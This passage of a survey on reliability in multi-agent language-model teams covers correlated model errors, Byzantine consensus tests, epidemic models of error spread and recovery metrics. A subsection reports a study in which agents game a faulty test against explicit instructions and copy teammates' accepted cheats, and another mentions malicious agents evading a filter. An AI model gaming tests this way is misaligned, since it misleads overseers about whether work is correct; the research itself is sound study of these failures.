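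The count also doesn't measure how likely faults are to happen together. If each of four machines independently fails 1% of the time, two or more fail at once about 0.06% of the time, which is enough to break a protocol that tolerates one fault. Seven machines, which tolerate two faults, break down only 0.003% of the time. But if a tenth of each machine's failures come from a bug that all the machines share, they all fail together 0.1% of the time, however many machines there are.

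Most systems that run Byzantine protocols use the same program on every machine, so the machines share its bugs, according to *PatchyBFT* (Vogel, Berger and Kapitza, 2026). Ethereum, a blockchain that handles billions of dollars, has a handful of independently written programs, but operators rarely take advantage of the choice. Writing a second version of such a protocol is slow and expensive, so Vogel and colleagues had language models rewrite functions in three existing protocols, then checked that the new code compiled differently and still worked. They could vary up to 65% of the code. In one trial, the rewriting happened to remove an unpublished bug that let one machine impersonate another.

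Different code may still contain the same mistakes. Vogel and colleagues leave open whether versions of a program written by different language models fail independently, and cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which human programmers who worked separately made correlated errors. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how the programmers work would do little to prevent this.

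### Copies of one model are not independent voters

In a team of language models, every agent can follow the protocol and still be wrong. Under the Byzantine bound, such an agent counts as honest if it reports its answer consistently, so the whole group can agree on a wrong answer. Designers hope that the majority will be right because different agents make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this hope on the answers of hundreds of models to multiple-choice questions. They looked only at cases in which two models were both wrong, and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer:

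| Set of answers | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm leaderboard | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| HuggingFace leaderboard | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, agreed on errors more often. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies, so better models will not necessarily make better juries. Some of the agreement may come from tempting wrong options or mistakes in the answer key, which would not carry over to every task.

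Correlation between errors translates into a number of effective votes. If k models vote and the average correlation between two models' errors is φ, the panel is worth

k/(1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent voters. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured φ = 0.39 for nine models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. The nine were worth 2.18 votes, and at this correlation no number of extra models could bring the total above 2.6. Their majority was right 72% of the time, about as often as the best single model, whereas independent voters of the same quality would have reached about 94%. On 51 of the 1,000 questions, all nine were wrong. A Byzantine protocol among nine agents allows for two faults.

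These questions were unusually hard to settle because Kohli deliberately included many that human annotators disagreed on. But the pattern appears elsewhere. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right for 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote of the models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) found that three models from different companies were equivalent to only 1.03 independent votes when they predicted share prices.

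Copies of a single model probably do worse than any of these panels, because they share everything that makes related models err alike. If φ were 0.8, nine copies would be worth 1.2 votes. Different prompts and random sampling vary the copies' answers somewhat, but don't give them different knowledge. These figures are for models that answer separately, and agents that exchange messages can also adopt one another's errors.

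### Language models that try to agree

Several studies from 2026 test whether language-model agents can reach agreement at all. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each agent in a group of 4, 8 or 16 a starting number between 0 and 50. All the agents then had 50 rounds to settle on any one of the starting numbers.

Of 600 runs without any faulty agents, 41.6% succeeded. The 14-billion-parameter model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs, and the 8-billion-parameter model in 15.8%. Success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Mentioning possible malicious agents in the prompt lowered the larger model's success from 75.4% to 59.1%. In the antivirus game of the last section, a known threat could make selfish owners better off, but here it only made the agents hesitate. When a group included a real Byzantine agent, success collapsed. Nearly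 all the failures were runs that never finished, rather than runs that stopped on a wrong result.

Filtering out extreme proposals helps agents agree. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, ran a similar game with 15 honest agents, each a model of 3 billion parameters. With two Byzantine agents, far fewer than the seven that the bound allows, groups agreed in 0% to 80% of runs, depending on the settings. When a program removed the highest and lowest proposals before each agent read them, agreement rose to between 90% and 100%. Even with no faulty agents, groups agreed in 100% of runs with a filter that assumed six, compared with 60% without a filter, perhaps because the remaining proposals were closer together.

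These results are encouraging, but the attack was easy to defend against. The Byzantine agents were instructed to push towards the ends of the range, and the filter removes extreme values. They were also not told about the filter. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that an attacker who stays inside the honest range could evade it. Most settings also had only ten runs.

Agents that answer questions have no highest and lowest values to discard, so *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) uses scores instead. Each agent rates its neighbours' answers, drops up to F that it rates below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. An earlier method relied on the confidence that each agent reported for itself, which a lying agent can set to the maximum. In a team of four strong agents, two weak ones and one such liar, all hearing one another, the strong agents'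 accuracy on 100 maths problems fell from 81% to 50% under the earlier method, but only to 78% under the new one. Even with the new method, the strong agents would have done slightly better by keeping their first answers.

A deeper obstacle to carrying over the theory is that LeBlanc and colleagues' guarantee relies on averaging, which always gives a result within the range of its inputs. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight models with up to 9 billion parameters revise their confidence in a claim after hearing another agent's, and found that they often do not average. Some revised figures lay outside the range of the two opinions, and sometimes a model moved away from the other agent's opinion. When Dhayalkar simulated populations of 10,000 agents with these measured rules, the populations based on four of the eight models became confident in false claims,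 whatever the network. Removing extreme messages would not prevent this, because the drift comes from how the receiving agent revises its confidence.

All these models except those of Lee, Yun and colleagues are small by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may well agree more reliably. But an ordinary program can do the averaging or count the votes, as the filter in Anand and Pappas's test did, so that agreement doesn't depend on how a model reads its messages.

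### Returning from any state

Distributed computing's best reply to the complaint about faults beyond the bound is self-stabilization, an idea older than the bound itself. Dijkstra (1974), in *Self-stabilizing systems in spite of distributed control*, asked for a system that returns to correct behaviour from any state, however it got there. In the terms of the third section, the basin of attraction of correct behaviour must include every state, so the system cannot get stuck in a failed one. The idea became prominent about ten years later, after Lamport had called it "a very important concept in fault tolerance".

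Dijkstra's first example is a ring of machines that must take turns. Suppose that four warehouse robots share a narrow crossing, and only a robot that holds a token may enter. No object passes between them. Each robot stores a number from 0 to 3, reads the number of the robot before it in the ring, and works out whether it has the token:

- Robot 0 has the token if its number equals robot 3's. When it has finished crossing, it adds 1 to its own number, going from 3 back to 0.
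- Each other robot has the token if its number differs from that of the robot before it. When it has finished, it copies that number.

If all four numbers are 2, only robot 0 has the token. It changes its number to 3, which gives the token to robot 1, and so on round the ring. Now suppose that a power surge scrambles the numbers to 1, 3, 0, 2. Three robots now have tokens. One way in which the ring can recover is this:

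| Step | Robot 0 | Robot 1 | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Robots with a token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the surge | 1 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Robot 3 copies | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 and 2 |
| Robot 2 copies | 1 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 and 3 |
| Robot 3 copies | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Robot 1 copies | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Recovery does not depend on this order. The other robots can only copy, so they run out of moves unless robot 0 keeps changing its number. Robot 0 therefore cycles through the four numbers, and because the other three robots can hold at most three of them, it eventually reaches one that no other robot has. It cannot move again until robots 1, 2 and 3 have copied that number in turn. All four numbers are then equal, and there is exactly one token from then on.

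Dijkstra found that the robots could not all follow the same rule. If they all copied, their numbers would become equal and none would have a token. In Ted Herman's alternative, identical machines pass tokens at random, and tokens that meet cancel out. *Proving the Herman-Protocol Conjecture* (2015) shows that a ring of N such machines needs at most (4/27)N² steps on average to get down to one token, or about 1,500 steps for 100 machines.

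Such figures matter because the definition requires only that recovery take a finite time. *Self-stabilizing Byzantine Agreement* (2009) points out that some early protocols combining self-stabilisation with Byzantine faults took exponential time to recover. The definition also does not require correct behaviour during recovery. In the first three steps in the table, two or three robots treat themselves as allowed to enter the crossing, and they could collide there. *Self-stabilizing Byzantine Fault-tolerant Repeated Reliable Broadcast* (2022) states that the system guarantees correct behaviour only after it has recovered from the last transient fault.

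Dijkstra's ring also assumes that robots move one at a time, read their neighbours' numbers correctly and keep following the rules. If robot 3 is stuck on one number for good, robot 0 soon ends up waiting for a number that never comes. Conversely, a protocol can tolerate permanent faults without being self-stabilising. Paxos, which keeps copies of data in agreement while some machines are down, can stop for good after a single transient fault even when every machine is running, according to *Self-Stabilizing Paxos* (2013).

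Later protocols combine the two guarantees. *Self-stabilizing Byzantine- and Intrusion-tolerant Consensus* (2021) treats a temporary breach of the one-third bound as a disturbance from which the system must recover. *Self-Stabilizing Replicated State Machine Coping with Byzantine and Recurring Transient Faults* (2025) presents a protocol that works even while disturbances continue. It tolerates Byzantine faults in up to a third of the machines while the memory of others, for example a sixth of them, is repeatedly corrupted.

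This answers much of the objection about faults beyond the bound, but not the one about shared bugs. *Loosely-self-stabilizing Byzantine-tolerant Binary Consensus for Signature-free Message-passing Systems* (2021) states the usual assumption that a transient fault may corrupt everything in a machine's memory except its program. If every machine runs the same faulty program, the group can return to a correct state and fail again in the same way.

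## How does one agent's error spread through a team?

An error spreads when other agents read it, build on it and pass it on. In a language-model team, one agent's output becomes part of the text others work from. Suppose the agent that plans a data analysis names a database that the company no longer updates. The agent that writes the code connects to that database, the agent that writes the summary cites it, and the reviewer sees that the plan, code and summary agree. By the Byzantine count in the last section, at most one of these agents is faulty, even though all three documents rely on the outdated database.

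### A model borrowed from epidemics

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) models the spread of an error the way epidemiologists model infections. The model follows one false claim through a team, round by round. For each agent i, sᵢ(t) is the probability that the agent relies on the claim in round t. An agent relies on the claim if its output asserts the claim or if its conclusion would not hold without it. Quoting the claim to reject it does not count.

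The model has three ingredients:

- The adoption probability β is the chance that an agent that relies on the claim passes it to one particular reader in one round.
- The correction rate δ is the chance that an agent that relies on the claim drops it in one round.
- The matrix A is the communication graph in numerical form. Its entry aᵢⱼ is 1 if agent i reads agent j's output, and 0 if not.

Every agent that i reads has a separate chance of passing on the claim. Agent i escapes only if all of them fail, so the probabilities of escape multiply:

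sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βaᵢⱼsⱼ(t))]

Here ∏ⱼ denotes the product over all agents j. The first term covers an agent that already relied on the claim and still does, and the second covers an agent that starts relying on it in this round.

While few agents rely on the claim, the equation is almost linear:

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA]s(t)

Here s lists the probabilities of all the agents, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves such a list unchanged. The claim gains ground in this early phase if

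βρ(A) > δ

where ρ(A) is the spectral radius of the graph, the largest absolute eigenvalue of A. It measures how quickly the number of routes through the graph multiplies with each step. In a ring where all agents read both their neighbours, a message can go two ways at every step, so ρ(A) = 2. In a complete graph of six agents, where everyone reads everyone else, it can go five ways, so ρ(A) = 5.

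With six agents, β = 0.1 and δ = 0.3, the ratio βρ(A)/δ is 0.67 for the ring and 1.67 for the complete graph. In the ring, the expected number of agents that rely on the claim shrinks by 10% a round. In the complete graph, it grows by 20% in the first round and then more slowly, because fewer agents remain to be convinced. There, the number levels off in the model at a little over a third of the agents. Agents keep correcting themselves and picking the claim up again from one another, so it can survive after the agent that introduced it has dropped it.

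This resembles the server overload in the third section, except that the size of the shock doesn't affect the final outcome. Above the threshold even a tiny error persists, and below it an error dies out even if every agent starts with it.

### How far errors travelled in tests

Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ by planting a random codeword in a team of five agents and letting the agents exchange messages for five rounds. They ran this 20 times for each graph, counted the agents whose output contained the codeword, and chose the values that best fit the model to the average spread.

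| Graph | Fitted β | Fitted δ | Spectral radius | Agents reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star: a hub exchanges messages with four others | 0.67 | 0.000 | 2 | 100% |
| Complete: everyone reads everyone | 0.37 | 0.025 | 4 | 98% |
| One-way chain: each agent reads only the one before it | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

The codeword meant nothing, so no agent had a reason to doubt it, which probably explains why the correction rates were so close to zero. The fitted values describe how readily agents copy text, and a recognisably false claim might spread less well. With δ this small, almost any graph that contains a loop lies above the threshold, so the threshold is little help in choosing between such graphs. The complete graph exceeds it by a factor of 59.

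In a further experiment, Xie and colleagues put an outdated notice about a change of data source into the standing instructions of the first agent to act. They tested teams of three or four agents, some with a reviewer agent, built with six popular software frameworks. In five frameworks, every agent ended up relying on the notice. In the sixth, LangChain, 89% did. When agents worked one after another, the error advanced one agent at a time. In teams with a coordinator, it spread to everyone once the coordinator had adopted it, and in teams with a shared chat, it reached everyone within three messages.

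The notice was plausible, and it was in the instructions, which a language model is trained to obey. The experiment therefore shows how far an error spreads when no agent has grounds to challenge it, but it is weaker evidence of how often agents would catch a mistake they could check.

### Errors at the centre and at the edge

In teams with a coordinator, how far an error spreads depends largely on who makes it. Xie and colleagues planted the notice with either the coordinator or one of the workers. When the coordinator had it, the infection rate was 100% with both LangGraph and CrewAI. When a worker had it, the rate was 9.7% with LangGraph and 15.9% with CrewAI. A worker's error can reach the other workers only through the coordinator, which usually did not adopt it.

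The linear model predicts the direction of this effect but underestimates its size. In the model, the early spread from an agent is proportional to that agent's entry in the leading eigenvector of A. In a star with one coordinator and three workers, the coordinator's entry is √3, or about 1.7, times a worker's, but the measured ratios were 10.3 and 6.3. One likely reason is that the model uses the same β for every link, while workers accept a coordinator's instructions more readily than a coordinator accepts a worker's report.

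Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, compared whole team structures. They took six existing systems and made one agent in each faulty, either by rewriting its role description so that it made subtle mistakes or by inserting errors into its messages. The teams wrote code, solved trick arithmetic problems, translated sentences and judged texts. Average performance fell as follows:

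| Structure | Who reads whom | Fall in performance |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | A top agent oversees others that also talk to one another | 5.5% |
| Flat | All agents talk to one another | 10.5% |
| Linear | Each agent passes its work to the next | 23.7% |

The paper's conclusion gives larger falls for the hierarchical teams, 9.2% and 12.1% for the two ways of introducing errors, but the ranking of the structures was the same for both methods and both models tested. Huang, Zhou and colleagues credit the top agent, which sees several versions of an answer and can pick the best one. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of structure, because each structure had only two systems, and the systems differed in size, prompts and roles. In the linear teams the faulty agent wrote the code, while in one of the hierarchical teams it was one of two debaters. Having a second agent do the same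 job may matter more than having a top agent. The models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, are also several generations old.

These results are compatible with the 100% infection from a coordinator's error because the main experiments put faults only in agents that did the work, not in those that directed it. When Huang, Zhou and colleagues also tried faults in agents that hand out tasks, the damage was greater. On coding, the flat team Camel scored 29.3 with a faulty assistant and 25.3 with a faulty instructor, and the linear team MetaGPT scored 26.8 with a faulty engineer and 22.0 with a faulty product manager. A coordinator can protect a team from its workers' errors, but the team then has little protection from errors the coordinator makes.

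### The chain that should have been safe

The one-way chain is a hard case for the spectral threshold. In their appendix, Xie and colleagues define the "layered" graph as five agents in a row, each reading only the one before it. This graph has no loops, so its spectral radius, ρ(A), is 0, and the condition βρ(A) > δ cannot hold for any β. The chain therefore counts as safe under the threshold, but the codeword reached 92% of the agents.

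The full model does reproduce this spread. The threshold fails because it describes only the long run. The error does eventually disappear from the chain, because once the first agent has corrected itself, it has nobody to relearn the error from. But at a correction rate of 0.5% a round, the first agent takes 200 rounds on average to correct itself, and the whole experiment lasted five. This is the transient growth described in the second section, where one-way influence let a disturbance grow before it faded.

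The threshold also ranks the graphs in the wrong order. Xie and colleagues tested a variant of the chain in which agents could also link back to the one before them. Extra links can never lower the spectral radius, yet the codeword reached 82% of agents in this variant, fewer than in the plain chain. With 20 runs per graph, the difference could be chance, but *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) reports the same kind of reversal. It compares a chain, a star and a complete mesh over 100 trials. The chain had the smallest spectral radius but built up about twice as much error as the other two.

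Its explanation is that every agent adds small random errors, which accumulate along a chain. The spectral radius describes only what happens to an existing error. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) nevertheless treats it as a "global stability indicator". Xie and colleagues more cautiously call their own ratio a heuristic for early analysis, not a "calibrated risk predictor". The chain shows that the ratio can be no more than a heuristic. A ratio above 1 can warn that loops will reinforce an error, but a ratio below 1 does not show that a team will contain one.

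### Many links for accuracy, few for containment

Removing most links between agents could limit the spread of errors, but agents also need links to compare their answers. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, work out when a single network can limit the spread and still allow enough comparison.

To estimate accuracy, they assume each agent takes a majority vote over its own answer and those of its neighbours. If each answer independently has a 65% chance of being right, an agent needs 16 neighbours to be right 90% of the time.

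For containment, they use an epidemic model in which agents can also reject a claim before passing it on. Let q be the chance that an agent that receives the claim adopts it. Let τ be the exposure that a spreading agent causes through one link before it corrects itself. The early growth factor is then

R = qτρ(A)

and the claim gains ground at first if R is above 1. If every agent has at least k neighbours, the spectral radius is at least k. The accuracy target therefore puts a floor of 16qτ under R. For a team of 32 agents with τ = 0.12, the two needs combine like this, if all agents have the same number of links:

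| Chance q that a recipient adopts the claim | R with 16 links per agent | Links per agent that meet both needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1/6 | 0.32 | 16 or more |
| 1/3 | 0.64 | 16 to 24 |
| 2/3 | 1.28 | None |

When agents are gullible enough, no network is both accurate and safe by this standard. The only remedy then is to make agents check more or correct themselves sooner.

The accuracy half of the argument is optimistic, because language models make correlated errors. At the correlation measured for the nine judges in the last section, any number of neighbours together would be worth at most 2.6 independent votes, and three independent votes of this quality are right only 72% of the time. Adding links would therefore never reach the 90% target, but each new link would still expose another reader to errors.

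### What a fixed message budget changes

The calculation assumes that an extra link carries the error at full strength. That suits a shared chat, where an additional reader costs the sender nothing. Niu and colleagues also consider senders with a fixed budget b of exposure, which they divide among their recipients. An agent with twice as many links then has half as much influence through each of them. The growth factor becomes

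R = qb

for every network, dense or sparse. The reason is a standard fact about matrices: if all entries are non-negative and every column adds up to b, the spectral radius is b. Under this rule, a designer can add links for accuracy without raising R.

The risk of an outbreak can vary even when R stays the same. Niu and colleagues simulated 32 agents with between 8 and 30 links each, 500 times per setting, and counted a run as an outbreak if at least seven agents spread the claim. With a fixed budget and R held at 1.2, between 15.8% and 28.2% of runs had an outbreak, depending on the number of links. Most runs therefore had no outbreak even though R was above 1. With a fixed strength per link and R = 0.64, 4.6% of runs still had one.

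R is an average, and a small team may not behave like the average. In the six-agent complete graph from the start of this section, R is 1.67. The one agent that relies on the claim corrects itself in the first round with probability 0.3, and all five others fail to adopt it with probability 0.9⁵, or 0.59. If these events are independent, the claim still disappears after a single round 18% of the time. A model of averages leaves out this chance variation, so it predicts a sharp threshold where the simulations show a gradual rise.

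Niu and colleagues then ran six copies of Grok 4.3 on 36 invented questions, with a false answer planted in one copy. Each of the other copies had a private source with a stated reliability between 74% and 90%, and saw the neighbour's false answer with a stated reliability of 80%. On average, 0.67 direct neighbours adopted the false answer in a ring, 1.33 in a network with four links per agent and 1.67 in the complete graph, which was a third of the neighbours in each case.

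The model followed the stated reliabilities in all 420 decisions, and only two of the six agents had a private source less reliable than 80%. In the 12 questions tracked to the end, the error spread to 20% of the other agents in the ring and 33% in both denser networks. In the complete graph, it spread to every agent whose private source was weak enough to be overridden, while in the ring it never reached some of those agents. The experiment confirms that more links mean more exposure, but it cannot show how readily agents accept errors when nobody tells them which sources to trust.

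### Following an error along the workflow

A threshold compresses a whole network into one number. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, instead measure how each agent responds to an error and combine the responses. Their method, REPA, works in four steps:

1. Run the team twice on the same question, once with an error planted in the input.
2. Have a separate language model compare the two runs and score, from 0 to 1, how much each agent's input and output changed. It gives separate scores for false facts, invented content, unfaithfulness to the source and irrelevance.
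3. From many such pairs, about 100 by default, fit two matrices for each agent. One turns changes in the messages that the agent reads into a change in its combined input. The other turns that change into a change in its output.
4. Treat every call to an agent as a separate step, so that three rounds of feedback become a longer workflow without loops. Multiply the matrices along each route from the planted error to the final answer, and add up the routes.

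This example uses single numbers in place of matrices. A researcher passes on 0.8 of an error in its input. Two checkers read the researcher's draft, and each lets half of the error through. An editor reads both checkers and lets through 0.6 of what each sends. Each route carries 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24 of the original error, so 0.48 reaches the final answer. If the editor also reads the researcher's draft directly, the error can bypass the checkers. That route adds 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48, which doubles the total to 0.96.

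Because the steps never loop back, the spectral radius is 0 in both versions of this team, but the sum over routes differs between them. That sum is always finite, so REPA needs no assumption about long-run behavior.

Yu and colleagues tested the predictions on new questions with three Qwen models and six kinds of workflow. The rank correlation between predicted and measured spread was 0.84, 0.85 and 0.83 for the three models. A regression from the planted error straight to the final output, ignoring the workflow, reached 0.58, 0.46 and 0.36. Knowing which agents read which others' output therefore helps a good deal in predicting which set-ups are the most vulnerable.

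REPA is much worse at predicting the amount of damage. Its average error was between 0.22 and 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1, barely better than the regression's 0.25 to 0.26. Across ten subject areas, the rank correlation ranged from 0.50 to 0.93. REPA needs the measured size of the planted error as input, so it can predict how a known error will spread but not whether one will occur. It also depends on the model that does the scoring. In a separate check, that model's scores agreed well with those of two stronger models for false facts (0.87, where 1 is perfect) but less well for invented content (0.60).

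When Yu and colleagues planted an error in the input that all agents shared, accuracy on questions that combine several documents fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, averaged over the six workflows. When they planted it with a single agent, accuracy fell by about 2 to 4 points. Some of the difference arises because a shared error reaches more agents in the first place. It also leaves no agent with a clean version to compare against. The size of the drop from a shared error also depended on the workflow. It was smallest for a team with feedback rounds, which fell from 34% to 28%, while a team in which every agent read every other agent's output fell from 38% to 8%.

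Tracing the routes also helps to find the faulty agent, because an agent with no fault of its own can produce bad output when it receives bad input. When Yu and colleagues disabled one agent, REPA identified it in 77% of cases, compared with 43% for a method that looked only at how much each agent itself changed. In another test, disabling agents cut accuracy to about 17%, and restoring only the agent that REPA selected raised it to about 31%, close to the intact team's 32%.

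### When later agents catch the error

Agents can also correct what they read. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) passed answers about subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire through chains of two or three models, each of which rewrote them. In chains of three, a score for unsupported content fell from 0.42 at the first agent to 0.27 at the last. They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next, and found that 55% of the steps corrected or weakened an unsupported claim and only 7% made one worse. Another 15% deleted a claim or overcorrected it, and factual accuracy fell slightly, from 78.9% to 76.9%.

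This is weaker evidence for correction than it seems, because the averages for each model imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first and Llama 3 always wrote third. The fall in the score may therefore reflect the order of the models rather than the benefit of repeated review. Even so, the contrast with the outdated notice is plausible. A language model has learned a lot about DNA, but it has no way to check where a company moved its data. The correction rate δ depends on what the reader can check, which a single value for a whole team doesn't capture.

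The experiments of Huang, Zhou and colleagues fit this reading. Code with syntax errors did less harm than code that ran but did the wrong thing, because other agents noticed the syntax errors. Obvious errors sometimes even helped. In one case an agent spotted a planted bug and asked for a correction, and the rewrite also removed an older, unnoticed bug. But a comment stating that the bug had been fixed was enough to make all six systems accept faulty code.

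Explicitly telling agents to check each other's work limited the damage from a faulty agent. Huang, Zhou and colleagues told every agent in a linear coding team to challenge what it received, and added an inspector that read and corrected all messages. Without these measures, the team scored 76.2 when no agent was faulty and 43.3 with a faulty coder. With both measures, the team with the faulty coder scored 75.0, recovering 96% of the loss.

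### Cheating that agents copy

An agent may also copy something it knows is wrong. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. Their instructions forbade any trick to pass the test and told them to report the task if it was impossible. An agent counted as cheating if its code returned the wrong answer that the test expected.

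When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code and see whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. GPT-5.6 Terra cheated 17% of the time with no accepted cheat in the record, 58% with one and 68% with three. These rates are a small test of the epidemic model, which treats each exposure as an independent chance of infection. One exposure roughly halved the share of agents that stayed honest, from 83% to 42%, so three independent exposures should have cut it to 11%, with 89% cheating. Only 68% cheated, which suggests that some agents, or some problems, resist however often the cheat appears. If so, a model with one β for everybody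 will overestimate how far a cheat spreads.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 others always wrote honest code. Among the remaining agents, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

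The planted cheater cannot explain all of the cheating. It had six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents free to choose, yet 11% cheated in the first round after its cheat appeared. In another experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, with no cheat in view. Some agents evidently worked out the trick once they saw that honest work did not pass. Contagion and a shared temptation therefore both contributed, and comparing 44% with 2% does not separate their effects.

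In these networks, the cheating did not carry over to the next problem, on which none of the 3,055 agents cheated. It did persist within a single conversation. After seeing a cheat accepted, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one accepted.

### The cost of a late correction

Xie and colleagues argue that an error becomes harder to remove the longer a team builds on it. A correction in the second step contradicts only one sentence, but by the sixth step it also contradicts the design, the code and the test plan based on that sentence. They measured this by counting the rounds of work the error had contaminated before a correction arrived. The count was 1.0 for a correction at step 2, 2.9 at step 4 and 3.9 at step 6.

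These figures only weakly support the argument, because the count would rise with time even if every correction worked immediately. They show that a late correction leaves more work to redo, but not that the team resists correction.

Vaid's experiments offer better evidence of resistance. An honest agent posted a warning in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule against cheating. Of the agents that read the warning, 20% cheated if the record showed a cheat without a label, and 82% cheated if the automatic check had already marked the cheat as accepted.

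When agents could read in the record that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, copying fell only from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated themselves. Agents can still learn how to pass the test from a rejected cheat. Nobody has yet tested whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop the copying.

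Early warnings were far more effective. When the record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. In the large networks, cheating was at 12% after three rounds when the honest agents gave warnings, compared with 30% when they stayed silent. Vaid therefore recommends warning the team before the system accepts any work, and accepting code only after it passes tests that the agents cannot see.

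## How can recovery over time be measured?

Researchers record what a group achieves over time after a disruption (the performance curve) and compare it with what the group achieves without one (the reference curve). The gap between the curves shows how much performance the group lost, for how long, and whether it returned to normal. Researchers often reduce this gap to a single number to rank systems, but very different recoveries can have the same number.

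### What a performance curve shows

Suppose the warehouse robots normally move 100 boxes an hour. At minute 10 a robot breaks down across the main aisle. The rate falls steadily to 40 boxes an hour by minute 12, then climbs steadily back to 100 by minute 20. The reference curve is a flat line at 100, and five quantities describe the gap:

| Quantity | In the example |
|---|---|
| Depth of loss | 60 boxes an hour |
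| Time to the lowest point | 2 minutes |
| Time to recover | 8 minutes from the lowest point, or 10 from the breakdown |
| Area lost between the curves | 5 boxes |
| Level finally reached | 100 boxes an hour |

Recovery can also be measured as a rate of change. Here the fleet regains 7.5 boxes an hour in each minute of recovery. *Causal resilience curves* (2023), which studies breakdowns in metro services, sorts the usual measures into magnitudes, durations, areas and rates. *Recent Advances in Resilient Multi-Energy Systems Against Climate Change* (2026) uses nearly the same groups for energy networks and adds statistical indicators. Many papers call the curve a "resilience curve", but *A resilience glossary shaped by context* (2023) recommends "performance curve", because the vertical axis usually shows performance.

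The time to recover depends on the level at which recovery counts as complete. In the example, the fleet is back at 90% of its normal rate after 8 minutes and 40 seconds, and at 100% after 10 minutes. This threshold matters more when recovery slows down towards the end, as it did for the robot in the first section. If the shortfall of 60 boxes an hour shrank at a return rate of 0.5 per minute, the fleet would reach 90% after 3.6 minutes and 99% after 8.2, but it would never reach 100%.

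Recovery can be measured by how long it takes, although some systems never recover. Engineers who run computer services often report the mean time to recovery, and *MTTR-A* (Or, 2025) adapts this measure to language-model teams as the time needed to detect that a team's reasoning has drifted and bring it back on course. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (2026) estimates that an agent needs 1 to 2.5 seconds to reason its way around one failed tool, such as an email service that is down, and 3 to 4 seconds when three tools fail at once. Another type of agent in the same comparison did not recover when tools failed in unanticipated combinations. It carried on to the end with steps missing, so its recovery time was effectively infinite.

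A mean time to recovery is misleading unless it comes with the share of failures that never ended. If nine failures last two seconds each and a tenth never ends, the mean is two seconds for the nine that ended and infinite for all ten. A curve that counts finished tasks could miss the tenth failure, because the agent finished its task despite the failure.

### The resilience triangle

In 2003 Bruneau and colleagues proposed measuring the damage from an earthquake by the area between the curves. *A Novel Approach to Climate Resilience of Infrastructure Networks* (2022) describes their measure as the total loss of quality from the earthquake to full recovery:

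loss of resilience = ∫ [100 − Q(t)] dt, from t₀ to t₁

Here Q(t) is the quality of the infrastructure at time t as a percentage, t₀ is the time of the earthquake and t₁ is the time of full recovery. In the simplest case, quality drops at once and then climbs back in a straight line, so the lost area is a triangle equal to half the depth of the drop times the duration of the recovery.

The warehouse fleet's lost output also forms a triangle, even though its decline took two minutes. The triangle's area is half of 60 boxes an hour times 10 minutes, or 5 boxes. A fleet that dropped by only 30 boxes an hour but took 20 minutes to recover would also lose 5 boxes. Different disruptions can therefore have the same area, just as they can have the same total loss, the measure used for networks in the fourth section.

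Recoveries that start and end at the same points can also have equal areas. The fleet could climb from 40 to 100 boxes an hour over eight minutes in any of these ways, and each time it would lose 4 boxes during the climb:

- It improves steadily.
- It stays at 40 for four minutes and then returns to 100 at once.
- It jumps to 70 at once, stays there for the full eight minutes and then jumps to 100.

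In *Resilient-By-Design*, Mahmood, Samarakoon and colleagues (2024) raise this problem for wireless networks and describe a remedy, the cumulative resilience function. It tracks recovery at every moment, and its slope is the speed of recovery. Three minutes into the recovery, the fleet has regained 37.5% of its loss in the steady case, nothing in the delayed case and 50% in the stepwise case. The function keeps the information that the area discards, but anyone ranking the three recoveries still has to decide which part of it matters.

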